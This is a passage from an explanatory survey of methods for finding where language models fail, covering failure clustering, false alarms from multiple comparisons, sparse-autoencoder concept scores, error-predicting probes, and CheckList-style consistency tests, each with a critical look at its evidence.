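The main result concerns how quickly a tester can find the weak spots of a new model. Saban left out one model at a time, formed the groups from the other 17, and ran the missing model on a small sample of tasks. The sample gave an estimated ranking of the groups, from the one the model failed most often to the one it failed least often. Saban compared this with the ranking from all the available tasks, using Kendall's rank correlation:

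τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 is what guessing would give on average. Saban reached a correlation of 0.81 with 50 tasks by spreading the sample over the groups, while 50 tasks chosen at random gave 0.34. The 25 groups form 300 pairs, so if there are no ties, these correlations mean that about 272 and 201 pairs are in the right order. The correlation measures only how well the sample recovers one model's order of weaknesses, not whether the groups correspond to real skills.

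| Number of tasks | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Spread over the benchmarks | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Spread over Saban's groups | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The method looks best with a sample of 50 tasks. At 25 it barely beats random choice, and at 100 it does slightly worse than a sample spread over the six benchmarks, which requires no clustering. The averages are also uncertain, at 0.81 ± 0.13 and 0.34 ± 0.21.

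Some of the groups are also doubtful. Twelve of the models had no results on three of the benchmarks, so Saban filled in 55% of the grid with averages. A second language model checked the names of an earlier set of 15 groups and judged that only 54.7% of the sampled tasks fitted them, although 93.3% did in the arithmetic groups. Some of the failures are also hard to believe. In a group about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the tasks it attempted, while the much older Llama 3 70B failed 7%. All four recent models failed 453 of 500 basic Python exercises. These failures seem more likely to come from faulty scoring than from a lack of skill. Saban suspects a scoring fault in a related experiment with conversations, where GPT-5.4 failed 99% of the time on a group of 21 tasks that no other model failed. Clustering by pass and fail can't separate scoring faults from real weaknesses,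 so a tester should read some of the answers before accepting a group.

### Searching for failures with new questions

All the methods described so far are limited to the items in an existing dataset. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from benchmark questions but has a language model write new ones. This model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, can search the web and run Python code to establish the correct answer.

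The new questions form a tree in which each one descends from an earlier question. To decide which question to follow up next, ProbeLLM gives every candidate a score:

score = *E*/*N* + β √(ln *M* / *N*)

Here *N* is the number of follow-ups the search has made through that question, *E* is how many of them the model got wrong, and *M* is the number made through its parent. The first term favours questions that have led to many failures, and the second favours questions the search has rarely tried. A follow-up can move to a new topic or change a detail of the same question. Each model gets 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks.

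Next, a language model describes what went wrong in each wrong answer, and HDBSCAN clusters the descriptions together with the questions. A language model then summarises the failure in each cluster. The prompt includes a few typical failures and some from the edge of the cluster, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. The correct answers are included to keep the summary from claiming too much.

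For DeepSeek-v3.2, ProbeLLM found 10 clusters of failures and the existing benchmarks found 4, although the total number of clustered failures was similar (about 108 and 121). In ProbeLLM's tests, GPT-3.5, from 2023, got 75% of its questions wrong and had 16 clusters, while GPT-5.2, from December 2025, got 29% wrong and had 5. These are not error rates for ordinary use, because the search deliberately looks for questions the model is likely to fail.

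The number of clusters depends on the search as well as the model being tested. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 70B wrote the questions, GPT-5.2 had 10 clusters instead of 5. Many failures belong to no cluster, including 32% of Grok 4.1 Fast's and 51% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

Human reviewers judged 93.6% of the reference answers to be correct, which is good for automatically written questions but leaves 6.4% that may be wrong. If each of those caused a correct answer from GPT-5.2 to be marked wrong, they would account for more than a fifth of its 29% error rate. Because the search follows up on whatever produces failures, one question with a wrong reference answer could also lead to several more.

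### Fifty false alarms in a thousand tests

A statistical test at the 5% level gives a false alarm for one sound slice in twenty. If a tester checks 1,000 slices and none of them is truly weak, the expected number of false alarms is

1,000 × 0.05 = 50

This is the multiple-comparisons problem, and it arises even with far fewer tests. Chung and colleagues calculate that eight independent tests have a 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. When slices overlap, the average number of false alarms stays the same, but they tend to occur together, and a tester may mistake several related alarms for confirmation of one another.

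Most of the flagged slices can be false alarms even when some slices are truly weak. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 slices are weak, and that the test detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It then flags 16 weak slices and 980 × 0.05 = 49 others, so about three quarters of the flagged slices are false alarms.

One response is to test each slice at a stricter level. Dividing 5% by 1,000 gives 0.005%, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but the test will then miss many small slices that are truly weak. Slice Finder uses a more lenient procedure that limits the proportion of false alarms among the slices it reports. EvalTree makes no correction, although its tree can have hundreds of branches, and leaves the tester to choose a suitably low threshold.

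The more general remedy is to confirm each slice on fresh data. The tester sets some items aside before the search, lists the suspected slices, and only then tests them on those items. The example above has 65 suspected slices. If the fresh set is as large as the first, a second test at the 5% level will confirm about 13 of the 16 real weaknesses and only two or three of the 49 false ones. The tester can also correct for 65 comparisons instead of 1,000. Few other corrections can handle a search that involved several arbitrary steps, such as choosing an embedding and then clustering. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) argues for using held-out data even in such cases.

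Fresh data also gives a less biased estimate of how weak a slice is. When an algorithm selects a slice for its low score, that score is probably partly due to chance, so the slice will usually do somewhat better on fresh data, even if the weakness is real.

### From a group of failures to a correct description

To test a slice on new items, the tester needs a description that determines which items belong to it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, studied how well people can write such descriptions. They showed groups of 20 photographs to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object-recognition model was failing. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of the model's errors. The researchers then collected new photographs that fitted each description.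 They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the object in general.

Of the 136 descriptions with enough photographs, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for descriptions based on Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Domino helped considerably, but more than a quarter of the descriptions based on it would have led a developer to pursue a problem that didn't exist or was much smaller than it seemed.

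A description that fitted the group well was no more likely to be correct. The correlation between correctness and the number of photographs that matched the description was 0.06. Even when at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, only 60% of the descriptions were correct, about the same as for the two algorithms overall. This can happen because the algorithms choose photographs partly because the model got them wrong. For example, an algorithm might present 20 photographs of stop signs in snow, most of which the model missed. The description "stop signs in snow" fits all 20, but the model may recognise hundreds of other stop signs in snow.

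People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups the algorithms found. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. The study used photographs, which people can compare at a glance. A group of 20 long prompts would probably be harder to summarise.

In newer systems, a language model usually writes the descriptions. Human reviewers gave ProbeLLM's descriptions high ratings for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. But a rating of how well a description fits the known failures is similar to the measure that didn't predict correctness in the study by Johnson and colleagues. Showing the language model similar questions that were answered correctly should help, but only testing new questions that fit the description can confirm it.

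*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore separates discovery from confirmation. An algorithm like Domino proposes a slice, and a second program, SemSlicer, collects all the items that fit its description, whether the model got them right or wrong, so the tester can calculate the error rate on the whole slice. Often a model that does badly on the proposed examples does no worse than usual on the full slice.

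Sometimes a search finds no common description for the failures. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports a search for new types of rewording that make a Qwen model fail, guided by a score computed from the model's internals. The rewordings fell into 12 clusters, but the most over-represented cluster was only about 1.08 times as common as expected. The leading clusters were either tied to particular content or combined synonyms, changes of voice and general restructuring. The researchers had to name any new type before they saw the final results, and they named none. The failures may cut across linguistic categories, or the search and the clustering may have missed the pattern. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

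## Can a model's internal concepts show where it is weak?

A tester with access to a model's activations can also group test items by what the model represents while it processes them. Suppose an internal signal is strong whenever the text contains a date. If the model is often wrong when that signal is strong, dates may be a weak spot. The tester can find this without having thought of testing dates beforehand.

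### From activations to named features

While Llama 3.1 8B reads a text, each of its layers computes a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and reuses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separately trained network that helps to disentangle them. It converts the list *h* into a much longer list *z*, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds *h* from *z*:

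*z* = σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

Training sets the numbers in *W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂, and σ turns negative values into zeros. The aim of training is to make this sum as small as possible:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α · (penalty for active entries)

The first term is small when the rebuilt list is close to the original, and the penalty is small when few entries of *z* are active. Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active entries. For example, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trains autoencoders that keep only the 64 largest entries for each token.

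Each entry of *z* is a feature, and its value shows how active the feature is on that token. The features have no names at first, so a program collects the passages where each one is most active, and a language model uses them to write a short label, such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions".

### A score for every concept

In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) use these features, which they call concepts, to search for weaknesses. They published the method, called Competency Gaps, in December 2025 and revised the paper in June 2026.

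For each benchmark item *i*, the method averages a concept's activation over all the tokens in the question, so that long questions don't count for more. Call this average *s*ᵢ, and let *m*ᵢ be the benchmark's score for the model's answer, from 0 to 1. The model's performance on the concept is the average score, weighted by how active the concept was:

performance = Σ *m*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *s*ᵢ

Suppose three items have scores of 1, 0 and 1, and the concept's activations are 0.2, 0.8 and 0. The performance is

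(1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0) / (0.2 + 0.8 + 0) = 0.2

although the model got 67% of the items right. The wrong answer counts four times as much as the first right answer, and the other right answer doesn't count at all. The method calculates this figure separately for each benchmark in which the concept is active and then takes the plain average.

A second score, coverage, is a concept's total activation in a benchmark divided by the average total for all concepts, so 1 means average coverage. A concept counts as missing if its coverage is almost zero across the whole set of benchmarks.

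Bohacek and colleagues tested five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The ten main benchmarks cover factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. Running the autoencoder adds only a few percent to the compute needed to run an 8B model, but the tester needs a trained autoencoder and the model's activations.

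### What the method found in Llama 3.1 8B

The analysis of Llama used about 45,000 concepts. The highest-scoring included concepts about programming, such as "Iteration or traversal through sequences in programming", and about expressing a commitment to help. The lowest-scoring included "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests", "Historical date and time period formatting" and a concept about programs that check for palindromes. Bohacek and colleagues treat the palindrome concept as reasoning about letters. They take the low scores for time and letters as support for the method, because earlier research had reported that language models have trouble with both.

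A concept's performance shows only how often Llama answered the benchmarks' questions correctly when the concept was active in them, so it is easy to read too much into the concept's label. None of the ten benchmarks tests programming or scores refusals. The low score for polite refusal could come, for instance, from questions about stereotypes that contain offensive statements. Another low-scoring concept was about adjusting the contrast of images, although Llama 3.1 8B handles only text. The researchers read the passages that had activated this concept and found scripts and tutorials for image editing.

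The method also found 314 concepts, just under 1%, that were missing from all ten benchmarks. Many involve the assistant discussing itself, such as "The assistant explaining why it needs more information", and others are about law. The concepts about the assistant may be missing partly because the method processes only the questions, and these concepts would mostly be active in a chat model's answers.

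Coverage findings are easier to check than performance findings because a tester can search the benchmark. In MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the concepts "Cuba" and "invasions or military conflict" almost never appeared together. A keyword search and a manual review confirmed that MMLU has no question about the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### How stable are the scores?

Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out a random 20% of the items each time. The standard deviation of the performance scores was only 0.014. This understates the uncertainty, because any two runs share most of their items. Averages over random 80% subsets vary about half as much as averages over new samples of the original size would:

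√((1 − 0.8) / 0.8) = 0.5

The reruns also can't show whether a concept scores low because its items are hard, since most of the same hard items appear in every run.

In another check, Bohacek and colleagues kept Llama's benchmark results but took the concepts from Gemma 2 2B and its autoencoder. The scores had a similar distribution, and some of the themes matched. For example, Llama's low-scoring concept "Explaining time requirements and duration" corresponds roughly to Gemma's "Dates and numeric sequences". They stress that the match is between themes rather than individual concepts. Both analyses used the same questions and the same Llama results, so faulty questions or an unusually hard group of them would affect both.

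The comparison with an earlier system, AutoDetect, offers limited support for Competency Gaps, which reported gaps in nearly every category and so would agree with almost any list of weaknesses. AutoDetect uses language models to write and grade test questions in 116 categories. It found Llama weak in 43 of them, and Competency Gaps reported gaps in 42 of those. But Competency Gaps also reported gaps in all 73 remaining categories, for a total of 115 out of 116. For Gemma, it reported gaps in all 116.

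The definition of a gap probably contributes to this. A concept counts as a gap if its performance is below about 0.007, which requires nearly all of its activation to fall on items the model got wrong. More than 8,000 of Llama's concepts met this condition, and many of them were probably active in very few items. Llama got 42.7% of the problems in the MATH benchmark right, so a concept active in just three of those problems and no other items would have a 0.573³ ≈ 19% chance of scoring zero. Across 45,000 concepts, that could produce thousands of false alarms. For three of the other models, Bohacek and colleagues listed only concepts that were active in at least five benchmarks and 50 items, a sensible minimum for any use of the method.

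### Does a low score mean a weakness?

Even with plenty of items, a concept can score low because it happens to be active in hard questions. Bohacek and colleagues call this the hard-question confound. Suppose a benchmark consists half of competition problems, of which a model gets 40% right, and half of easy sums, of which it gets 90% right. Its accuracy is 65%. A concept for long numbers is equally active in 100 of the competition problems and 25 of the sums, and the model does as well on these as on the rest of each type. The concept's performance is

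(100 × 0.4 + 25 × 0.9) / 125 = 0.5

which is well below 65%, although long numbers made no difference.

Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave correcting for difficulty to future work. One possible correction would be to subtract comparable models' average score on the same item from each *m*ᵢ. A negative result would mean that the model does worse than the comparable models when the concept is active.

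Ratings of how hard people find a question would be a poor substitute for a measure of how hard it is for the model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of difficulty on about 4,000 mathematics contest problems, using results from the students who had taken the contests. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's activations, to predict how hard each problem was for students and how often the model would solve it. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation between predicted difficulty for the model and difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 as the model's reasoning effort increased from low to high.

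The method also can't detect a concept the model lacks, because that concept has no feature, even though missing concepts might cause the most serious errors. Bohacek and colleagues accept this limit. They interpret a low score as a sign that the model has a flawed or partial version of a concept and can't apply it well. They also point out that the method measures skill only by benchmark scores, so it doesn't treat an active concept as evidence of skill.

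The labels are another source of error. An autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many to check by hand. Language models label them, and according to *DECODE* (2026) these models are prone to writing unfaithful descriptions. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature labelled "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". Tests on new sentences showed that its main trigger was informal French. A tester who relied on the label would have investigated the wrong slice.

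Their system tests labels in this way and revises them. The best label was a revised one for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which language model wrote the labels. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the original label was compared with up to four revisions. If all five were equally good, one of the revisions would rank first 80% of the time by chance.

Some features have no single meaning that a label could capture. The labels "Coding snippets and equations" and "Terms related to medical research and methodologies" fitted one feature about equally well. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) explains that sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct a model's activations accurately with few active features, and that merging concepts that often occur together can be the best way to do this.

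Many features can also share one label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 hand-labelled features from two small models. Of these, 82.1% had the same label as at least one other feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". Repeats are expected when features come from several layers, but ten features from a single place in one model were all labelled "she". A low score on one of them would not establish a general weakness with "she", since the other nine might score well.

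Finally, the features depend on which autoencoder is used. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Only 30% of the features were shared. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study of 96 smaller autoencoders for GPT-2, an older model, a feature had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Features that rarely reappeared had little effect on GPT-2's predictions. Their labels mentioned fragments of words 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features, which more often concerned phrases and grammatical roles. Features for grammar may therefore be more dependable than features for spelling or punctuation.

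Bohacek and colleagues reply that agreement between broad themes is enough for a tool meant to suggest gaps. That is reasonable if the tester then checks each suggestion, and their paper gives an example of such a check. The concept "Foreign languages, names" had scored low for Qwen3-4B. They wrote a logic question about two people and ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model was right 80% of the time without names and 30% of the time with them.

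They call this direct evidence of a real weakness, but ten runs per version are too few to be sure. If the names made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about 7% of the time. The test also used only one question. It had no version with names such as John and Peter, so it can't show whether the problem is with foreign names or with names in general.

### Comparing two models on the same words

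The hard-question confound is less of a problem when a tester compares two models on the same text, because both are tested on the same hard words. *BehaviorBox* does this with a sparse autoencoder, although its features don't come from inside the models under comparison. A separate model, Longformer, computes an embedding of 768 numbers for each word in its context. The method appends the probabilities that the two compared models gave to that word, then trains an autoencoder with 3,000 features on the resulting 770 numbers. It gives the two probabilities extra weight because the autoencoder might otherwise ignore them.

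The words that activate a feature most strongly form a slice. The method keeps a slice only if the models' probabilities for its words clearly differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then writes a label, which the researchers check and sometimes correct.

They applied the method to about 80 million words from web pages, books, code and other sources. Llama 2 7B predicted this text better overall than its chat version, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 9.9 compared with 13.9. Yet of the 26 features that distinguished the two models, 17 favoured the chat version. One of the 17 covered "were" in hypothetical phrases such as "if you were", where the chat model's probability was typically 0.14 higher. The number of features does not measure overall quality, especially as some are near duplicates.

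To test whether such differences also appear when models write freely, the researchers generated 500 texts each with Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B. They predicted which model would use each of eight words or symbols more often. Six predictions were confirmed at the 5% significance level, and three of those would remain significant after correcting for the eight tests. The features again changed somewhat with the random starting values, and the researchers suggest combining results from several runs.

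### Are internal features better than text embeddings?

Bohacek and colleagues considered grouping benchmark items with an ordinary text embedding but rejected it for two reasons. The embedding is independent of the model under test, so the groups may not correspond to anything the model represents. Its numbers are also harder to interpret than sparse features.

The second reason supports using sparse features from any source, and *BehaviorBox* gets them from an external embedding. The check with Gemma's autoencoder weakens the first reason. If roughly the same gaps in Llama can be found with another model's concepts, those gaps may depend more on the content of the questions than on anything specific to Llama.

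Research on predicting errors provides a more direct comparison, although it uses the full activations instead of autoencoder features. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations of six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, at the end of each question and before the answer. They averaged the activations separately for the questions a model went on to answer correctly (μ₁) and incorrectly (μ₀). The difference *w* = μ₁ − μ₀ is a direction from "wrong" to "right", and a new question with activations *h* gets the score

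(*h* − μ) · *w* / ‖*w*‖

where μ is the midpoint of the two averages. For comparison, they trained classifiers on external embeddings of the questions.

Both predictors were trained on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. The table shows their AUROC on TriviaQA and on other material, with ranges across the six models. AUROC is the chance that the predictor scores a question the model gets right higher than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5.

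| Test questions | Internal activations | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On new TriviaQA questions, the embeddings predicted errors better for five of the six models. On the three other sets of factual questions, the activations did better in 17 of 18 comparisons. These results give some support for using internal features to predict errors on unfamiliar subjects, but an external embedding may do as well or better on questions like those already tested. Neither method was much use on GSM8K.

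Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a probe's predictions for mathematics improve if it is trained on mathematics problems. Their probe reached an AUROC of 0.78 for GPT-OSS-20B at its low reasoning setting. At the high setting, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell to 0.64. A more complex probe recovered most of the loss, reaching 0.76. The decline may be partly because the probe reads the activations before the model starts reasoning, and the model can correct an unpromising start during a long chain of reasoning. The decline matters because many current models reason at length before they answer.

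Even at 0.64, a probe can help a tester decide which questions to examine first. But it only ranks individual questions by risk and doesn't identify what the risky ones have in common.

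## How is a consistency test built?

A tester who suspects that a model mishandles negation or tense can write a test for just that ability. The best-known method is CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues presented in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), along with free software that produces test sentences in bulk.

### A grid of abilities and test types

CheckList begins with a grid whose rows are abilities and whose three columns are types of test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten abilities to start with: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, coping with typos, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, what pronouns refer to, who did what to whom, and logic. For each cell, the tester considers what a good model would do. Some cells stay empty. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote no invariance test for negation in sentiment analysis, since adding "not" should change the sentiment.

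Suppose a model labels remarks about airlines as positive, negative or neutral. The table gives one test of each type.

| Test type | Example | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I didn't love the food." | Any label except negative |
| Invariance | "I want you guys to be the first to fly to Cuba", with "Canada" in place of "Cuba" | The label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1 |
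| Directional | "your service sucks", with "You are lame." added | The positive score rises by more than 0.1 |

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. To write hundreds of them quickly, the tester uses a template, which is a sentence with slots:

I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}.

Each slot has a word list, such as "love, like, ..." for the verb. If the three lists have 5, 10 and 20 entries, the software produces 5 × 10 × 20 = 1,000 sentences, and the model being tested should label all of them negative. A language model can help fill the lists. For "I really ___ the flight", RoBERTa suggested "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester only had to sort these into positive and negative verbs.

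An invariance test makes an edit that should not change the output, and a directional test makes one that should change it in a particular direction. For both, the tester can start with real texts, such as tweets, and run a perturbation function on them. This is a short program that makes the same kind of edit throughout, such as replacing every place name with another. Real texts are more varied than templates, but it is harder to write an edit that works in all of them.

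A directional test that depends on the model's confidence can be impossible to fail. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, found that a BERT sentiment model had an average confidence of 0.97 on CheckList's test sentences. From 0.97, confidence can rise by only 0.03, so the model cannot fail a test that counts only a rise of more than 0.1 as a failure.

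### Checking answers without an answer key

Ribeiro and colleagues edited airline tweets that nobody had labelled. They didn't need labels because they used metamorphic testing, an idea from software engineering that dates from 1998. A tester often can't easily say what a program should output for a given input, but can say how two outputs should relate. A program that squares numbers must give the same result for *x* and −*x*, so a tester can catch some errors without calculating any squares. A search engine should find more pages for "software" than for "software testing", and a tester can check this without knowing the true numbers.

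Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a rule as an implication:

*R*(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *S*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

If the inputs are related by *R*, the outputs must be related by *S*. In the invariance test above, *R* means "*x*₂ is *x*₁ with a different place name" and *S* means "the labels are equal". In the directional test, *S* means "the second score is not clearly higher". When *R* holds and *S* does not, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but the tester may not know which.

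However, such a test misses errors the model repeats. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers and tested 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, using about 561,000 pairs of inputs. The outputs broke the relation in 18% of cases. The original inputs came from labelled datasets, so the researchers could also check how many errors the method had missed. The original answer was wrong in about 37% of pairs, a high figure partly because one of the four tasks often has several acceptable answers. The metamorphic test flagged only roughly a quarter of these wrong answers, or 10% of all pairs. It also flagged another 11% of pairs in which the original answer was right, either because the model got the edited version wrong or because the alarm was false.

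### What CheckList found in 2019 and 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services in November 2019, together with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. The table shows the percentage of test cases each one failed.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place name replaced | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
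| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |

BERT was 91.5% accurate on film-review sentences that contained a negation, yet it failed on most of the simple template sentences with the negation at the end. Reviews usually contain other words that indicate their sentiment, and the template sentences leave these out.

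Failure rates measured on templates, though, are weak evidence of how often users would meet the problem. Hundreds of sentences from one template differ by only a few words, so a model tends to get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. A result of 84.8% is therefore closer to a single observation about one construction than to hundreds of independent observations.

BERT and RoBERTa models also had to identify whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Both were about 91% accurate on the standard data. "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" mean the same thing, but BERT failed on 65.8% of such pairs and RoBERTa on 98.6%. "Is Jordan Perry an advisor?" and "Did Jordan Perry use to be an advisor?" differ in meaning, and BERT failed on 61.8% of pairs like these and RoBERTa on 96.8%.

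RoBERTa's failures suggest that it may rely on the order of the names. It also failed every pair like "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?", where the names stay in the same order but the meaning changes. A model that relied on name order would fail both this test and the one with Anna and Benjamin. Another result seems to contradict this explanation, but a labelling error may account for it. RoBERTa had a 100% failure rate on pairs such as "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?", which a model relying on name order would get right. Luz de Araujo and Roth noticed that the released test labelled these pairs as having the same meaning, apparently by mistake. If Ribeiro and colleagues scored RoBERTa with those labels, it actually classified all of these pairs correctly.

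A template also lets the tester change one word and keep everything else fixed. A BERT model for reading comprehension was given short texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is", followed by the question "Who is a doctor?" It wrongly picked the man in 89.1% of cases when the doctor was a woman, but wrongly picked the woman in 3.2% of cases when the doctor was a man. With "secretary" the bias was reversed. The model wrongly picked the woman in 60.5% of cases when the secretary was a man, and the man in 4.0% when the secretary was a woman.

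Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with some training in language technology two hours to test the BERT model for duplicate questions, to find out whether the method helps people who know little about a task. The six who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 serious bugs, the six who had the list of abilities found 5.5, and the six who also had the templates and word suggestions found 6.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from the one-page list. The templates mainly made each test larger, with an average of 198 cases instead of five. Participants rated the seriousness of their own bugs, but a person who had written no tests rated them again and reached nearly the same totals. The participants wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the study provides no evidence about the other two types.

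Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service. The team already tested negation and kept a collection of past bugs, but it still found many new bugs with about 20 tests.

### The same tests for chat models

A sentiment classifier receives only the text, but a chat model also receives an instruction, such as "What is the sentiment of this sentence?" Cho and colleagues keep the instruction fixed and edit only the text, because rewording the instruction might also change the answer. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes their tool, which has four built-in tasks and lets users add others by writing a prompt in a short file. Simple programs make the easy edits, such as typos, and a language model makes the harder ones, such as paraphrases or changes from active to passive.

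In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) adapted CheckList's abilities to test GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now well behind the leading models. They took 50 chat messages and 50 yes/no questions and edited most of them by hand. The models passed 74% to 94% of the sentiment tests, depending on the ability and the prompt. On the questions, they passed 60% to 88%, or 64% to 98% when the prompt included background information. With 50 items, one answer changes the result by two percentage points, so small differences between abilities or models mean little.

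### When the edit changes the right answer

All these failure rates depend on the tester having correctly predicted how the edit affects the right answer. In an example from CheckList, Cuba is replaced with Canada in a wish for an airline to be the first to fly there. The new wish makes little sense, but the sentiment is probably the same. If a program replaced Jamaica with Alaska in "The pool was as warm as the sea off Jamaica", the sentiment would change.

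Tense is a bigger problem because its effect depends on the task. "The food was good" and "The food is good" are equally positive, but "Is she the president?" and "Was she the president?" can have different answers. Cho and colleagues' catalogue therefore lists the edit "change tense" twice, once for sentiment analysis, where the output should stay the same, and once for yes/no questions, where it should change. The second rule does not always hold, since someone who was president last year may still be president now.

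Hand-written edits can also be faulty. Racharak and colleagues' rule for negation required the edited question to have the opposite answer, but they changed a question about whether it would be "common" to find a penguin in Miami to ask whether it would be "not uncommon". The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so a model that correctly answered "no" to both questions would fail. Negation had the lowest pass rate in every version of their question test, and faulty edits may be part of the reason.

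In another case, a model labelled "The traffic is heavy" negative and "She thinks the traffic is heavy" neutral, which the researchers considered possible gender stereotyping. But the edit also turned a statement into a report of someone's opinion, and only a version with "He thinks" could separate the two effects. Similarly, GPT-4o changed its answer when a question about seating every US Chief Justice on an aeroplane was edited to say every female Chief Justice. The edited question had no sensible answer because no woman had held the post.

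A few bad edits can produce a large share of the failures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 edits change the right answer, and the model changes its answer correctly each time. A test that expects no change counts all 50 as failures. If the model is truly inconsistent on 5% of the other 950 pairs, that adds about 48 real failures, so about half of all the failures are false. If a better model is inconsistent on only 1% of those pairs, only about 10 of its 60 failures are real, so testing better models requires a smaller share of bad edits.

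Many reported failures turn out to be false when people check them. Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, generated 8,000 edited texts with four tools, one of them CheckList. The models appeared to fail on 3,262 of these texts, and three people judged each text in a sample of 500 of the apparent failures. In 44% of cases the edit had changed the right answer, so the failure was a false alarm. The judges found that 71% of the edits had changed the meaning and 57% read unnaturally. One tool had replaced "charged" with "indicted" in a question about leaving an iPhone plugged in "after 100% charged". These figures combine all four tools. Unlike CheckList, the other three search for edits that will make a model fail, so CheckList's share of false alarms may be lower.

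Cho and colleagues manually checked 967 test failures by large language models and judged 62% to be real. The most common cause of false alarms was a bad edit, such as a misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul". If 62% holds for all the failures, the true failure rate was about 11% rather than 18%. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers checked equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation. Repeating the test would not have removed the bad edits. Of the false alarms they caused, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real failures.

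### Getting cleaner edits

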